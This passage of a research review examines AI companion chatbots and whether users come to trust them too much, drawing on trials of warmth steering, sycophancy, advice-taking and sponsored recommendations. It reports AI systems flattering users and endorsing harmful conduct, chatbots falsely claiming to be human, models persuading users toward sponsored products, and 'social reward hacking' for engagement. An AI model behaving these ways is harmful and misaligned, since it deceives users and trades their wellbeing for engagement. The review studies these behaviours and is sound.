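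Kirk and colleagues call the harmful version "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its score in a way that defeats the purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to create more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, the system uses social cues to get longer conversations, more disclosure or higher ratings while harming the user's long-term wellbeing. Training that rewards long conversations could produce this behavior even if no one at the company intends to manipulate users. Kirk and colleagues think these unintended cases may be the most worrying because they are the hardest to spot.

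They then pose three dilemmas, which Dana's case illustrates. Milo could agree with her about her sister tonight, or disagree because that might be better for her a year from now. If it disagrees and persuades her, it is unclear how much the decision is still her own. And if it comforts her every time the sisters quarrel, she may get less practice at making up. Kirk and colleagues don't claim to solve these dilemmas, but they suggest that a companion might deliberately make some kinds of help less convenient, or offer evidence and arguments to a user who wants to change. They also call for oversight that would help people notice patterns in the relationship that they would reject on reflection.

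Friends, books and marriages also change what people want, so a change in someone's wants can't be wrong in itself. Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence. Asking Dana in December whether she approves doesn't settle the question, because Milo has helped shape her judgment by then. Her judgment in January isn't decisive either, since she may have been too fond of a sister who treated her badly. The test is still useful in extreme cases. If Dana wouldn't approve of the change in either month, knowing how it came about, something has gone wrong.

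Defenders can also argue that a company that decides what is good for Dana's future takes on more power over her than one that merely pleases her, and that it must watch her moods to do this well. In *AI Companions*, a set of recommendations for the organisation All Tech Is Human, Polgar and Ferentinos want operators to keep evaluating the emotional effects of their products, including signs of growing dependence, but also to collect as little data as possible and delete it soon. An operator could do some of both, but the less data it keeps, the less it can know about how a user has changed over a year.

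Kuyda partly agrees with the reformers. Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship* reports a talk in which she said that AI should aim at human happiness, not engagement, and that companions were not ready for children. The disagreement is over whether companies that earn money from users' attention will build that kind of AI unless someone forces them to.

### Public, non-profit and on-device companions

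One answer is to change who owns AI companions. According to the Bennett School, the UK Council for Psychotherapy has argued that governments should invest in public AI companions to relieve pressure on health services. Schneier (2024), in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, argues more generally for publicly funded models alongside commercial ones. Future of Good's *Could a national, public 'CanGPT' be Canada's answer to ChatGPT?* notes that Switzerland, Sweden and the Netherlands are building AI systems with public services in mind, though these are not companions.

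Public ownership would remove the shareholders, but not every incentive to keep people talking to a chatbot. A health service with a long waiting list would still have one, because therapists cost more. Some people would also rather confide in a company than in the state. A charity like the one imagined earlier as Milo's owner might do better on both counts, but it would have to raise money, and donors tend to like high usage figures.

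Another answer is to run the companion on the user's own phone or computer. The user downloads the model's weights, and the device runs the model and stores the memories. The operator then can't read the conversations unless the app sends them back, and it can't replace the model unless the user accepts an update. Polgar and Ferentinos recommend making local processing the default where possible. The drawbacks are that the model is smaller and usually less capable, the companion may be lost along with the phone, and no one would be able to notice a crisis.

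Running locally also does not reduce sycophancy, which is in the weights the user downloads. A public body could train the model differently but might still store every conversation on its servers. A reformer who wants to fix both problems therefore has to change both how the model is trained and where it runs.

Rob has done part of this himself. Lani runs on a platform he wrote that uses several language models at once. He has far more control over her than Dana has over Milo, and he is less exposed if one company withdraws its model. But his messages still go to the companies' servers if the models run there.

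### Where the three positions part

Critics, defenders and reformers mostly agree that people respond socially to chatbots and that some users get comfort from them. They disagree on six questions, and evidence could help settle nearly all of them.

1. Does regular use raise trust? Critics expect it to, through habit. Defenders expect users to learn what a companion is good for, which could lower their trust as easily as raise it. Reformers would want to know which companion, and what its developer trained it to do.

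2. Is the trust deserved? This depends on how often a warm chatbot is right and on how discreet its operator is. A defender who says that users know what they are doing needs fairly good answers on both.

3. Does the revenue reward dependence? If operators earn more when users can't stop, the critics' suspicion has a basis and Kuyda's hope for self-regulation looks weak. If they earn as much from contented users who come and go, much of the case for public or non-profit ownership falls away.

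4. Who gets the data? Defenders who rely on informed choice need users to know the answer. Reformers want little for anyone to get. For critics, the operator's access is already a reason for users to hold back.

5. What does a change by the operator do to users? If people shrug it off, the operator's power over the companion matters less than critics think. If they grieve, then even a user who chose freely and judged well has taken on a risk she can't control.

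6. Do users end up better off? A clear yes would go a long way towards vindicating the defenders, though it would not answer Turkle's moral objection to simulated care. A clear no would embarrass them badly. If the answer varies with the design of the chatbot and the way people use it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests, reformers have the most to work with, provided they can say which designs help.

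## Whether regular use makes people trust chatbots more

Kirk and colleagues ran a large trial with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They assigned chatbots at random and followed the same people over time, as a test of growing trust should. The trial gives unusually detailed evidence of how weeks of talking to a warm chatbot affect people, but it did not measure trust, either in the chatbot or in AI in general. It measured liking, attachment, reliance, self-disclosure, beliefs about AI and well-being, some of which are close to trust.

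### A dial for warmth

In spring 2025, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second group of 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. Both groups talked to Llama 3.1, a language model whose weights Meta has published, so the researchers could adjust its internal workings.

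A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces a word. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. The first kind joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user's life. From these pairs they trained one further list of numbers, v, known as a steering vector. Adding v to the activations at a certain layer makes the model more likely to produce the first kind of reply, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. If a stands for the original activations, the adjusted ones are

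a′ = a + λv

where λ works like a dial. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at −1 it is cold and formal, and at +1 it is very warm. Each participant got one of five settings at random: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

Writing "be friendly" in the instructions would have been simpler, but users can override a chatbot's instructions. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" moved chatbots that had only written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, but moved the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, so the trial compares a warm and flattering chatbot with a cold and less flattering one.

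Chance also decided whether participants discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Nobody went without a chatbot.

### Liking it less and missing it more

The table gives the average difference between the warm versions (λ above 0) and the cold ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
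| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
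| Belief that AI assistants really are conscious | +4.9 |

Most participants still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, whichever version they had. Comfort with sharing was high throughout, averaging 68 out of 100, so the warm versions had little room to increase it.

Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth, as people tired slightly of the warm chatbot and got used to the cold one. Liking and attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of around 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 existing models on the same scale, the median 2025 release came out at about 0.28. Newer models tended to be warmer than older ones, so ordinary products were moving towards the setting that people found most attractive.

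Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can crave the next bet while enjoying each one less. The trial's average results show a mild version of this split.

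This pattern need not be a bad sign because, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens. They are more worried because participants also felt less understood as the weeks went on, and this decline was fastest with the warm versions. The end of the study explains part of the result, since most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily task. Losing the task can't explain why the warm versions left people sadder, because every participant was losing it.

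At the end, participants could finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. On average, they were no more likely to do so with the warm versions than with the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of those people felt worse about it afterwards.

### One extra case for every eleven people

Kirk and colleagues also looked for the same split in individuals, estimating each participant's trend in liking from the daily ratings and in wanting from the weekly answers about sadness. Liking fell while wanting rose in 23% of participants, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence is forming. Both rose in 45% and both fell in 18%. In the remaining 14%, liking rose while wanting fell.

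The researchers then compared people who had a warm chatbot and personal topics, the combination most like companionship, with people who had a cold chatbot and politics. They used a measure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm, which is how many people have to meet a risk before it produces one additional case:

NNH = 1 / (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the shares of each group that show the pattern. The result was one extra case per 11 people, so the shares differ by about nine percentage points. With the researchers' reported odds ratio of 1.70, this implies shares of roughly 27% and 18%. Changing only the warmth or only the topic gave one extra case per 23 people.

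Nearly a fifth of the people who discussed policy with a chatbot that avoided friendliness also showed the pattern. Because they were talking to an AI too, the figure doesn't show how many cases companions cause compared with no chatbot at all, and dividing Character.AI's 12 million monthly users by 11 would not give that number. A "case" is also not an illness. The main analysis classifies people by the direction of each trend and ignores its size, so someone whose enjoyment fell and sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone in real trouble. The trend in sadness rests on just four weekly answers, the last given when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The result is good evidence that warmth and personal talk push some people in this direction, but it doesn't reliably show how many companion users are dependent.

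### No lasting gain in well-being

After a month, the emotional and social health of people who used a warm chatbot did not differ from that of people who used a cold one. Participants felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary).

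Compared with the second group, who had only one session, the politics group ended the month a little better off and the personal group about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal group missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of sessions.

A single conversation with a chatbot about a personal problem does no more lasting good than one about hobbies. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk for twenty minutes to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT at the time. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. The advice group felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight afterwards, but two to three weeks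 later the two groups felt about the same. This trial also had no group without a chatbot, and neither trial set out to recruit people in crisis.

### Does trust grow with use?

Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to measuring trust itself. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version knew nothing about the participant, another remembered earlier sessions, and a third had a summary of the participant's answers to a long questionnaire. With all three versions, people rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over the five days, felt closer to it, and became more willing to take its advice. These increases were small, between 0.08 and 0.19 of a standard deviation per session.

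Participants' ratings of how appropriate the replies were did not change. If participants had been discovering that the chatbot was better than they first thought, these ratings would probably have risen too. This is weak evidence that they were growing familiar with the chatbot rather than learning how good it was, since a reply can be appropriate without being competent.

In the longer trial, however, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate helpfulness after every conversation, and the ratings stayed flat over the month for both warm and cold versions of the chatbot. Ratings for conversations about personal matters fell relative to those for political ones. Perhaps people form most of their good opinion of a chatbot in the first few days.

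The results for reliance were different. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, by about 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. The gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts grew from about 4 points to 9. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so differences in who signed up can't explain these results. The gaps could have widened because scores fell in the politics group, but either way, weeks of personal conversation left people more reliant on the chatbot and more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than weeks of political conversation did.

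People may not notice how open they have become. Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation. The number rose over the five days, and it rose fastest with the chatbot that remembered. Yet users of that version did not report disclosing more than other users did.

Evidence from people who chose their own companions is thinner. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites a study by Marita Skjuve and colleagues that followed Replika users over time and found that trust and self-disclosure deepened in their relationships with the chatbot. Interviews like these can show how trust grows, but people who stop trusting a companion are likely to stop using it, so later interviews about continued use leave them out.

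Donated conversations avoid some of the problems of asking people about themselves. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen (not the philosopher), Li and colleagues (2026) read 114 conversations from 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out pure role-play. They marked messages that showed "parasocial trust", defined as treating the chatbot's personal advice or judgement as credible. They found it 201 times, but in only 22 of the conversations. It coincided with signs of harm 21 times, 11 of which involved dependency. One man kept asking a character called Psychologist how to read the behaviour of a girl he liked. A woman with a difficult family found relief in talking to a character called Lexa and returned to it for advice.

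The overlap does not show that trust caused the dependency, and the two are hard to separate in a transcript. The man asked Psychologist whether he should just go on living as he was, which shows that he wanted an answer but not that he would believe it. Nguyen and colleagues use what is evidently the same message to illustrate both parasocial trust and "emotional deference", which they count as a separate behaviour. They also had little evidence on whether trust grew over time, because only 63 participants supplied chat histories with usable dates, and half of those histories spanned no more than a few hours.

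On present evidence, people probably come to think better of a chatbot over the first few days. It is still unknown whether this continues for months, as critics of companions suppose. The evidence is stronger that reliance and openness change over a month when the conversations are personal.

### Little trust, plenty of advice taken

Surveys of young people seem to point the other way. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the American non-profit Common Sense Media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Half did not trust companions' information or advice, 27% trusted it somewhat, and 23% trusted it quite a bit or completely. Muldoon and Mullally found similar results among Britons aged 18 to 24. About 24% trusted a companion's advice completely or quite a lot, 42% somewhat, and 35% little or not at all.

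Both surveys included people who had never used a companion. They made up 28% of the American sample and about a fifth of the British one. The share of American users who answered "do not trust" could be anywhere from about 31%, if every non-user gave that answer, to 69%, if none did. Robb and Mann also count teenagers who trust companions "a little" among those who do not trust them. So the surveys show that strong trust is uncommon among young people, but not how common distrust is among users.

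Differences by age are weak evidence that trust does not grow with use. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 27% trusted companions' advice, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Common Sense Media's press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* calls this an "AI literacy gap". Older teenagers trust companions less even though they have had more time to use them, but this could be because they have also had more time to become sceptical in general.

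People turn to companions even when their trust is low. In the British survey, 40% had asked one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. Only 24% had high trust, so at least 16% of all respondents sought such help without it. Some of them will have trusted the chatbot somewhat, which may be sensible. In the American survey, a third of companion users had chosen at least once to discuss something serious with a companion instead of a person.

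The advice trial shows a similar pattern in adults. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot told Luettgau and colleagues that they had followed its advice. They knew the advice came from a language model, and the researchers had told them to treat it with caution. People followed health advice more often than career advice. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

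The headline figure overstates the chatbot's influence, however. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, so discussing a personal problem added about 16 percentage points. The answers were self-reported, and it is easy to say yes to a researcher. More importantly, the trial measured reliance, not trust. Someone who follows a suggestion to walk before work risks almost nothing and may have no view about the chatbot's reliability.

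### Trusting people, trusting habits or no trust at all

Use and trust could be related in three ways. People who are more trusting may choose AI companions, using a companion may build trust, or people may rely on companions without trusting them much.

The first could produce a large difference without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 50 people in a town are trusting and 50 are wary, and that 40 of the trusting and 10 of the wary take up a companion. Then 80% of users are trusting on the first day, compared with 20% of non-users. If the wary users also give up sooner, the gap grows every month, and a survey would seem to show that use had built trust.

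Selection does explain some of what surveys show. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues found that heavy users of AI were about eleven times as likely as others to have sought company or emotional support from it. Fabes and colleagues report that in a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent on it. But selection can't explain why the same people rated a chatbot as more competent on the fifth day than on the first, or why randomly assigned personal topics made people more reliant.

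Those two results favour the second explanation, at least over a few days or weeks. Neither result comes from a comparison with people who used no chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues also paid participants to come back and rate the same thing five times, which may by itself produce more favourable ratings.

The third explanation fits the advice-taking best. Chatbot advice is free, quick and often easy to try, so even somebody who doubts it may act on it. People also relied slightly more on the warm versions of Llama than on the cold ones, although they did not find the warm ones more helpful. Reducing a chatbot's influence may require changing something other than trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that people saw a flattering chatbot differently once it carried a warning, but were swayed by it just as much.

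All three probably apply, and they call for different remedies. Teaching users to be wary would protect those who need it if wary people stay away from chatbots, but it may achieve little if people already doubt the chatbot and act on its advice anyway.

### From one chatbot to AI in general

The strongest form of the worry holds only if trust in a companion spreads to other systems, and the evidence on that is indirect. After a month with a warm chatbot, people were about five points more inclined than users of cold versions to believe that AI assistants in general are conscious, so using one chatbot did affect beliefs about others.

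Kirk and colleagues found no such difference in the group that had one session, and they conclude that people generalise from one AI to others only after repeated conversations. That may be right, but timing could also explain the result. The four-week group answered at the end of its last session, while the one-session group answered about a month after its only conversation, when any effect may have faded.

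Believing that AI is conscious is different from trusting it. For example, someone might trust a medical chatbot less if they believed it had moods.

Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring trust, because they asked participants before and after the five days what they thought was reasonable for people in general to do with chatbots. Participants became more accepting of seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. The largest shift, about three-quarters of a point, was in their acceptance of sharing intimate information with AI systems. By the end, they were also more comfortable asking an AI chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the three groups, participants had become less comfortable asking people.

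These are changes in attitudes to chatbots in general, and the one about intimate information is directly relevant to sharing secrets. But approving of a practice is different from trusting a particular system one has never used, such as a bank's assistant. Without a group that used no chatbot, it is also hard to know how much of the shift came from being questioned about the subject for five days. It is plausible that using one chatbot changes people's beliefs and norms about others, but neither trial tested whether it changes their trust in other systems.

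### When trust becomes excessive

Luettgau and colleagues suspect that as people come to trust a chatbot more, they don't learn to check it where it is unreliable. If they did, the growth in trust would be harmless. Participants followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% reported following the high-stakes advice.

Advice that could do more harm deserves more checking, so indifference to stakes does look like poor calibration. But the trial recorded only whether people followed the advice, not whether they checked it first. A participant who consulted a pharmacist and then did as the chatbot suggested counts as having followed it. Reviewers also judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those from reaching participants. Following the advice was therefore often reasonable, and the trial doesn't show what people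 would have done with bad advice.

Using a chatbot reveals some things about it much better than others. Fabes and colleagues draw on an older theory by John Lee and Katrina See, in which trust in a machine can rest on how well it performs, how it works or why someone built it. Dana can learn about Milo's performance by talking to it, but she can learn little about the operator's purpose that way.

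In Common Sense Media's *Research Reveals Teens' Distrust In Tech Companies and AI-Generated Content* (2025), 64% of American teenagers said that technology companies cannot be trusted to care about their well-being. Yet in the survey by Robb and Mann, about a quarter of teenagers who used AI companions had shared personal or private information with them. These may be different teenagers, or some may distrust the company but confide in the character because only the character is present in the conversation. If the latter is true, asking people whether they trust "AI companions" mixes their distrust of the company with their trust in the character.

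### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive trial would recruit people who have never used a companion and randomly assign them to receive a warm companion, a plain assistant or no chatbot for at least six months. Comparing the companion group with the no-chatbot group would show the effect of having a companion, and comparing it with the plain-assistant group would show how much of that effect is due to warmth.

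Researchers would have to measure trust before, during and after the trial. Suitable questions already exist. *Warning labels shift perceptions* uses a scale that separates moral trust from trust in performance. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes feeling secure about relying on an assistant from believing that its information is unbiased, but it measured trust only after the conversation. In a new trial, participants would answer separately about the chatbot, the company behind it and an AI system they had never used, such as a medical chatbot.

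Questionnaires would not be enough, because people don't always do what they say. At intervals, participants would answer factual questions with the chatbot's help, and the researchers would make some of its answers harmlessly wrong. If a participant comes to accept a larger share of the right answers and a smaller share of the wrong ones, they have learned when to believe the chatbot. If both shares rise, their trust has grown without becoming more discerning. If they accept more of the wrong answers but no more of the right ones, they have become easier to mislead.

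To test for spread, the researchers would repeat the exercise with the unfamiliar system. Let T be trust in that system, measured before and after:

Spread = (T after − T before) with a companion − (T after − T before) without one

Subtracting the second change removes any effect that the news, or being in a study, had on everyone. Half of the participants could use the unfamiliar system with their companion's name and voice. If only that half trusted it more, their trust would be in the persona, not in AI in general.

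Trust in a chatbot with secrets needs a separate test, because there are no correct answers to check discretion against. The researchers could truthfully tell some participants that a different company would now hold their conversations, and see whether they became more guarded. People who trust the operator for good reasons ought to reconsider when the operator changes.

Such a trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, though measuring trust beforehand would reduce that number. It would also be hard to keep the third group away from chatbots for six months when ChatGPT alone has a billion monthly users. The researchers would have to record what that group used, and could only measure the effect of adding a companion to people's existing use of AI. An operator willing to publish the results could run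 much of the trial on its own app, where it already has the users and conversations and controls the model.

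## Whether warm chatbots deserve the trust they win

Dana can reasonably trust Milo more each month if Milo is as reliable as she thinks. Whether people trust warm chatbots too much therefore depends on how often the chatbots are right. Excessive trust would be especially serious if the qualities that win people over also made the answers worse. Researchers have tested this by making language models friendlier and counting their errors.

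### Friendlier models, more errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher published the main experiment, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o itself, further on the rewritten replies.

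The researchers gave the original and warm versions four sets of questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points in medicine. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than this average. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the same title uses the example of whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might first describe coughing as "an interesting response".

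Ibrahim and colleagues then added a personal remark to each question. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 12.1 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. Users of companion chatbots are likely to express both often.

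If a model is wrong 15% of the time, the earlier rule makes checking an answer worthwhile when a mistake would be more than about 6.7 times as bad as the effort of checking. For a sad user of the warm version, an extra 11.9 points of error lowers that threshold to about 3.7, so checking becomes worthwhile at little more than half the stakes.

Most warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. But Ibrahim and colleagues tested no commercial companions, and operators may train theirs more carefully. Quiz questions are also not much like an evening's conversation about a user's sister.

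### Can a chatbot be both warm and accurate?

Any further training can damage a model, whatever tone it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Errors rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors in the warm models.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same collection, including a version that kept ChatGPT's original replies. Training on this neutral version often did at least as much damage as warm training. A version of DeepSeek answered 49% of general knowledge questions correctly before this training, 35% after neutral training and 44% after warm training. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch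 between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions.

The result from Shi and colleagues shows that warmth may not cause all of a warm model's losses. It is weaker evidence against the comparison between warm and cold training, because in that comparison GPT-4o rewrote both sets of replies and the models trained on the same conversations. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which could have done more general damage to their models.

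Their second experiment supports Ibrahim and colleagues more than the title suggests. They built a smaller training set that resembled the tests, in two versions. One was warm throughout, while the other was direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm only when someone wanted emotional support. Accuracy on common misconceptions barely changed with either version. But training for constant warmth lowered all three models' scores on a test of whether pressure makes a model contradict the belief it otherwise expresses. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27. With the adaptive tone, Llama fell only to 0.42, and a Qwen model rose from 0.31 to 0.51. The test has only 125 questions, so small differences mean little, but these are large.

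The evidence therefore counts against chatbots that are always warm, but it doesn't rule out one that is warm when the situation calls for it. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave this possibility open, and suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together in training, or using examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

A chatbot can sympathise with a team leader whose colleague missed a deadline and still point out that the delay doesn't prove malice. That example comes from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight widely used models in 500 scenarios. A simulated user sent five messages, often pressing for a particular answer, and a second model scored the replies separately for sycophancy and for how fittingly they acknowledged the user's feelings. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, and when they were instructed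 to put accuracy first, their replies became cold.

So current models do not reliably manage both, though the scenarios are harder than ordinary conversation. The researchers wrote two candidates for each scenario and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept the one it failed. The failures show how models can behave under pressure, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary conversation.

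### People trust a chatbot that takes their side

Most of the questions Dana asks Milo are ones an encyclopedia can't answer, such as whether she was right to stay away on Sunday. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how chatbots judge their users' conduct and how those judgements affect people.

One study tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts of three kinds. On general requests for advice, people had endorsed the asker's conduct 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, although the forum had judged against the poster in every case. In a third set of prompts, describing harmful, dishonest or otherwise troubling acts, the models endorsed 47%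 of the acts. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, is apparently the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points.

In one case that The Decoder reproduces, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

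A friend's approval is worth something because the friend might have withheld it. Suppose that Dana is as likely to be right as wrong, and that Milo endorses her 90% of the time when she is right (an invented figure) and 51% of the time when she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is right once Milo has endorsed her is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51) ≈ 0.64

So Milo's approval raises the chance that she is right from 50% to only 64%. If Milo disapproves, that chance falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.49), or about 17%. She should take disagreement from a chatbot like this much more seriously than agreement.

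People seem to do the opposite. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

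Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more. Across the two experiments that reported this comparison, their confidence was 6 to 8% higher in its ability and 6 to 9% higher in its integrity. They were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their own view. This is direct evidence of badly calibrated trust, at least in the imagined disputes, where participants put more trust in the chatbot whose reply departed from most people's judgement.

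In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right. None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite and less trusting. The experiments also measured what participants intended to do about the conflict, not whether they did it.

Tone mattered less than agreement. One of the experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The difference in tone had no reliable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. *Personalized to Persuade*, an experiment with 407 people, likewise found no evidence that warmth influenced people through trust. Milo's endearments may therefore affect Dana's judgement less than its habit of taking her side. But if Ibrahim and colleagues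 are right, training a model to use endearments also tends to make it take the user's side.

Labeling replies as AI-generated may not help much. Participants who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but the reply swayed both groups equally. Some users want a chatbot that agrees with them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, quotes a participant who turned to her AI companion more often because she could count on it to agree with her.

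### Conversations in which people handed over their judgement

To see how often effects like those found in experiments with flattering chatbots occur in ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study, which came largely from Claude's maker, Anthropic, looked for the risk that a conversation would leave users with false beliefs, or that they would let Claude make moral judgements for them or take decisions that should reflect their own values. In some conversations, for instance, users asked Claude to write every line of their messages to a romantic interest and apparently sent them word for word.

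Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Among conversations that showed such a risk, signs of actual harm were more common when users were strongly attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. These rates are for Claude, a general assistant, and could be higher or lower on a dedicated companion app.

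The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell well below average where the text showed that users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Some users, for example, sent a message Claude had drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average where users had evidently come to believe something false, which they would not regret while they still believed it.

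These ratings are a problem for any developer who trains chatbots on user approval. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the chatbot too flattering. The ratings are weaker evidence of what users prefer, because each one covered a whole conversation and only some users leave one. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the models that score replies during Claude's training, using 360 prompts written to tempt a chatbot into taking over. In this test, choosing the replies the model scored highest did not make such behaviour much more or less common.

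The classifications are approximate. The model's severity rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale had only four levels. Because the researchers saw only single conversations, they would have missed anyone who regretted Claude's advice a week later and never mentioned it.

### Chatbots that claim to be human

When a user asks a companion chatbot whether it is human, the correct answer is always no. In tests that Phillips published with the Foundation for Information Policy Research, five of the seven chatbots said they were human, three of them while playing a character. Another, on the app Nomi, said it definitely thought it was human. Asked whether anyone on Nomi was an AI, it replied that it was "a Nomi" and couldn't say whether it was truly an AI.

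One character on Nastia claimed to be flesh and blood, while another admitted that it was not quite human and had no body. So a user who gets an honest answer from one character can't safely expect one from the next, even under the same operator. A false answer does little harm to a user who knows it is false, but it shows that the persona can override the truth on a simple point of fact. That gives her a reason to doubt the same character on matters she can't check.

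### Recommendations with a sponsor

An operator can also make a chatbot less reliable on purpose, by instructing it to favour a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

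| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
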